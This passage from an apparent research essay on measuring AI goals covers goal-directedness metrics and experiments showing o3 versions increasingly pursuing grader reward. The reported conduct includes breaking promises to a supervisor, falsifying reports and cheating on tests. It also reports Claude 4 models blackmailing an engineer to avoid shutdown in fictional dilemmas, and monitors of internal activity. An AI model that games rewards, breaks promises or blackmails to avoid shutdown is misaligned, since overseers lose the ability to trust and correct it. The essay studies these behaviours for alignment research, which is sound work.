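Training cannot easily remove the rival goal, because the grader decides what counts as success on every training input. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly anticipates the grader gets a high score, so training has nothing to penalise.

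There may also be more than two candidate goals. For example, a model might satisfy graders only to avoid being modified, and would stop once they no longer had influence over it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. An experiment that rules out "satisfy the user" therefore leaves several possible goals.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

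Several researchers have tried to define goals precisely enough to test for them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed that agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse might turn left when it smells cheese on the left. If the maze were rebuilt so that the left-hand passage led to the right-hand side, and the mouse learned to turn right instead, the goal of getting the cheese would explain its behaviour better than a habit of turning towards the smell.

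*Discovering Agents* is about whether something is an agent, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) is about which effects of an action an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for acting, so that it would have less reason to act that way if the effect were certain to happen anyway. In the grader example, a tester could fix the score regardless of what code the model writes, and see whether the model still writes code that works.

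*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. It defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which uses a range of hypothetical agents that pursue the same goal with different degrees of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. MEG measures how much better the most accurate of these agents predicts the real system's behaviour than chance does.

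Let U be a candidate goal, written as a function that scores outcomes, and let π be the real system's behaviour, meaning the probability of each option in each situation. Let P(U) contain, for every average score on U that is possible, the most random behaviour that achieves it. For each decision D, let |D| be the number of options and "obs" what the system can observe when it decides. Then

MEG(U, π) = max over p in P(U) of E [ Σ ( log p(D | obs) − log (1/|D|) ) ]

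The sum Σ covers all of the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues worked this out for a mouse with cheese on its left or right, each equally likely. The goal scores +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The imaginary agent that predicts it best also does so 80% of the time, and with natural logarithms its average accuracy is

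0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Predicting the mouse's move by tossing a coin would give log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The formula also gives Dennett's lectern a score of 0. A lectern that can only stay put has one option, so no goal can predict its behaviour better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues proved more generally that a system scores 0 for any goal whose outcome it cannot affect.

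MEG can show why a useful test of the two rival goals needs cases where they conflict. Suppose a coding model chooses between two styles. If the user and the grader want the same style in every test, and the model uses it 95% of the time, "satisfy the user" and "satisfy the grader" both score about 0.49. Now suppose the user and the grader want opposite styles in half of the tests, and the model uses the grader's style 95% of the time in both halves. "Satisfy the grader" still scores about 0.49, but "satisfy the user" scores 0, because the model matches the user in 95% of one half and 5% of the other, which is 50% overall.

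If the two parties disagreed in every test, both goals would score 0.49 again, because the model would reliably do the opposite of what the user wanted and MEG scores thwarting a goal as highly as achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention this property and suggest adding a minus sign to the score when behaviour does worse than chance.

Choosing which goals to test is harder. MEG can also search a class of goals for the one that best predicts a system's behaviour, which is useful when nobody knows what the system might be pursuing. But if the class is broad enough to include "do exactly what this system does", any system that behaves consistently gets the maximum score. Researchers therefore have to limit the candidates before they see the results, as i* analysts do with softgoals. The published tests of MEG were also small-scale, and a language model has far more possible outputs than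 a mouse that can move in two directions.

### How much effort a model puts into a stated goal

A model can fail at a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

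In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so the model should measure each block several times. Two blocks picked at random total 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could average 17.3 centimetres by measuring as carefully as it can, but its towers average only 16.6. Its score is its actual gain over random picking divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.6 / 2.3, or about 0.7.

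To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on each part of the task, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that made errors of the same size and used its estimates perfectly. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

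Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, although its output stated that it should probably take more measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. A prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but not to the level its measuring ability allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model as well as the task. All eight models are now old, so newer ones may score differently.

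A score below 1 has more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers or finish tasks quickly, and either aim would conflict with careful measuring. The experiment therefore shows that the models did not fully pursue the goal in the prompt, but not what they pursued instead.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probing, an attempt to read information about the goal from the network's internal activity. In the behavioural tests, irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected the agent, while changes that left the task equally difficult did not. Information found by probing would amount to an implemented goal only if changing it also changed the agent's behaviour.

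### Setting the user against the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two goals in the table. They could not simply state in a prompt that the user and the grader disagreed, because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. When they gave GPT-5.5 a prompt of this kind, it treated the prompt as a test and wrote code in the user's style.

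The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned by training copies of it further on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what each party preferred. For example, the documents might describe graders that reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The documents focused on the preferences, not on AI systems acting on them, so that the model could not just copy the behaviour.

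The documents had to describe two parties because early trials with documents that described only one had failed. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law, so it used comprehensions. The model cannot easily reason this way when the documents describe two parties who openly disagree.

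For each pair of parties, the researchers trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wanted feature f and the other party wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other party wants f

The gap is 0 if swapping the preferences makes no difference, and positive if the model tends to follow the grader. For their main comparison, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

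They applied this to four saved versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which developed its abilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early version to the late one, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gap changed little for pairs without the grader.

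The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could not complete the task without the tool. These are the shares of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
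|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what the grader rewarded. When given documents about a grader that rewards finishing, it broke the promise in 87% of runs, about as often as before it was given any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed its behaviour almost completely, with the promise unbroken in 91% of runs. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had a reason to falsify reports.

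To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it gave the wrong answer for the model trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this error to weak training of that model, which was built from a model that already tended to favour the grader. The error is still a reason to trust the change between versions of o3 more than the size of any single gap.

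The method also detected models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. For one of them, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

The rise in o3 might have occurred because later versions absorbed the documents better, which would magnify a preference they already had. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, and found that none adequately explained the results. But the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the versions they tested lacked the safety training that models normally receive before release. The researchers treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a particular range of inputs, not as a fixed trait.

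### Whether the word "goal" adds anything

A sceptic could object that "the model pursues the grader's approval" only summarises these percentages, and that talk of goals adds nothing except the misleading suggestion that the model has something like a human wish.

The best reply is that the attribution predicted behaviour outside the data it came from. Højmark and colleagues first saw the gap grow in the model's choice of loops, quotation marks and error handling. They then correctly predicted that beliefs about the grader would also affect the late version's honesty more than the early version's. The data on coding choices contained nothing about honesty or promises, so the prediction relied on the idea that the model produces whatever the grader rewards.

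The sceptic could accept this prediction and still avoid the word "goal" by calling the model's behaviour "sensitive to information about the grader", which is close to how Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking. The choice of words matters little, because this description, like an attributed goal, names an outcome and leaves open which actions will lead to it. The objection does succeed against attributions that predict nothing new, as with Dennett's lectern.

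### How far training can instil a stated goal

If a model pursues the wrong goal, its developers can try to train it to pursue the right one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one of these, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

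| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

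The models in the last two rows look equally good on these dilemmas, but the one trained on advice did best on a broader, automated test of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. "Act ethically" and "behave well in scenes like these" prescribe the same actions in such dilemmas, so training on them cannot distinguish between the two goals. Advice to users is very different from the test dilemmas, so a model that handles them well after training on advice has probably learned something more general.

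The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the rate rose to 19%. In other experiments, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

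In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a more direct example of how training can leave a model's goal undetermined. They trained models on documents about their intended values, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they had started with, so the examples of good behaviour were compatible with more than one set of values.

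Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI. The effects tended to disappear after the model had been trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Training on documents about well-behaved AI did not produce substantially different scores. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from inside Anthropic, not an experiment, but it is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who looked for the methods that generalised best and found that the most obvious one did not. Developers can evidently instil a stated goal to some extent,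 but they have to test how far it generalises.

### Adding the results to a goal model

None of these researchers connects such tests to goal models. One possibility, offered here as a proposal, is to let an analyst attach a record to each learned component with its assigned goal, the attributed goal that best predicts its behaviour, the evidence, and the conditions under which the two goals were seen to differ. For the late version of o3, it might look like this:

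| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assigned goal | Complete coding tasks without breaking promises |
| Attributed goal | Produce whatever the grader rewards |
| Evidence | Promise broken in 87% of runs when the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it rewarded honesty |
| Conditions in which they differ | The grader rewards finishing, and the task requires a forbidden tool |
| Rivals not yet separated | Wanting the grader's approval for itself, or as a way to avoid modification |
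| Version tested | Late in training, before any safety training |

In i*, the assigned goal would belong to the role and the attributed goal to the agent that plays it. In KAOS, the analyst could treat the conditions in the fourth row as an obstacle to the assigned goal and look for ways to resolve it. The developers could change the grader to penalise broken promises, or block the forbidden tool with ordinary code. Blocking the tool would prevent the model from breaking this promise whichever goal it had, but would not help with other promises.

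The record would need a new test result after any further training, much as a goal in Ishikawa and Matsuno's method returns to "feasibility unknown" when conditions change. It should also include how long the tests ran. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) warns that an agent working alone for a long time may gradually move away from the goal it was given, so evidence from short tasks may not apply to long ones.

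The kind of evidence is also likely to change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may learn less from reading what a model writes. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity instead. If such a monitor found a representation of the grader, and changing that representation changed the model's behaviour, the analyst could add an implemented goal to the record.

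Most engineers who use language models could not fill in this record themselves. Højmark and colleagues needed 36 retrained copies of each version of o3 and access to versions that OpenAI had never released. A travel company that pays to use a finished model has neither, so it would depend on the developer for the evidence.
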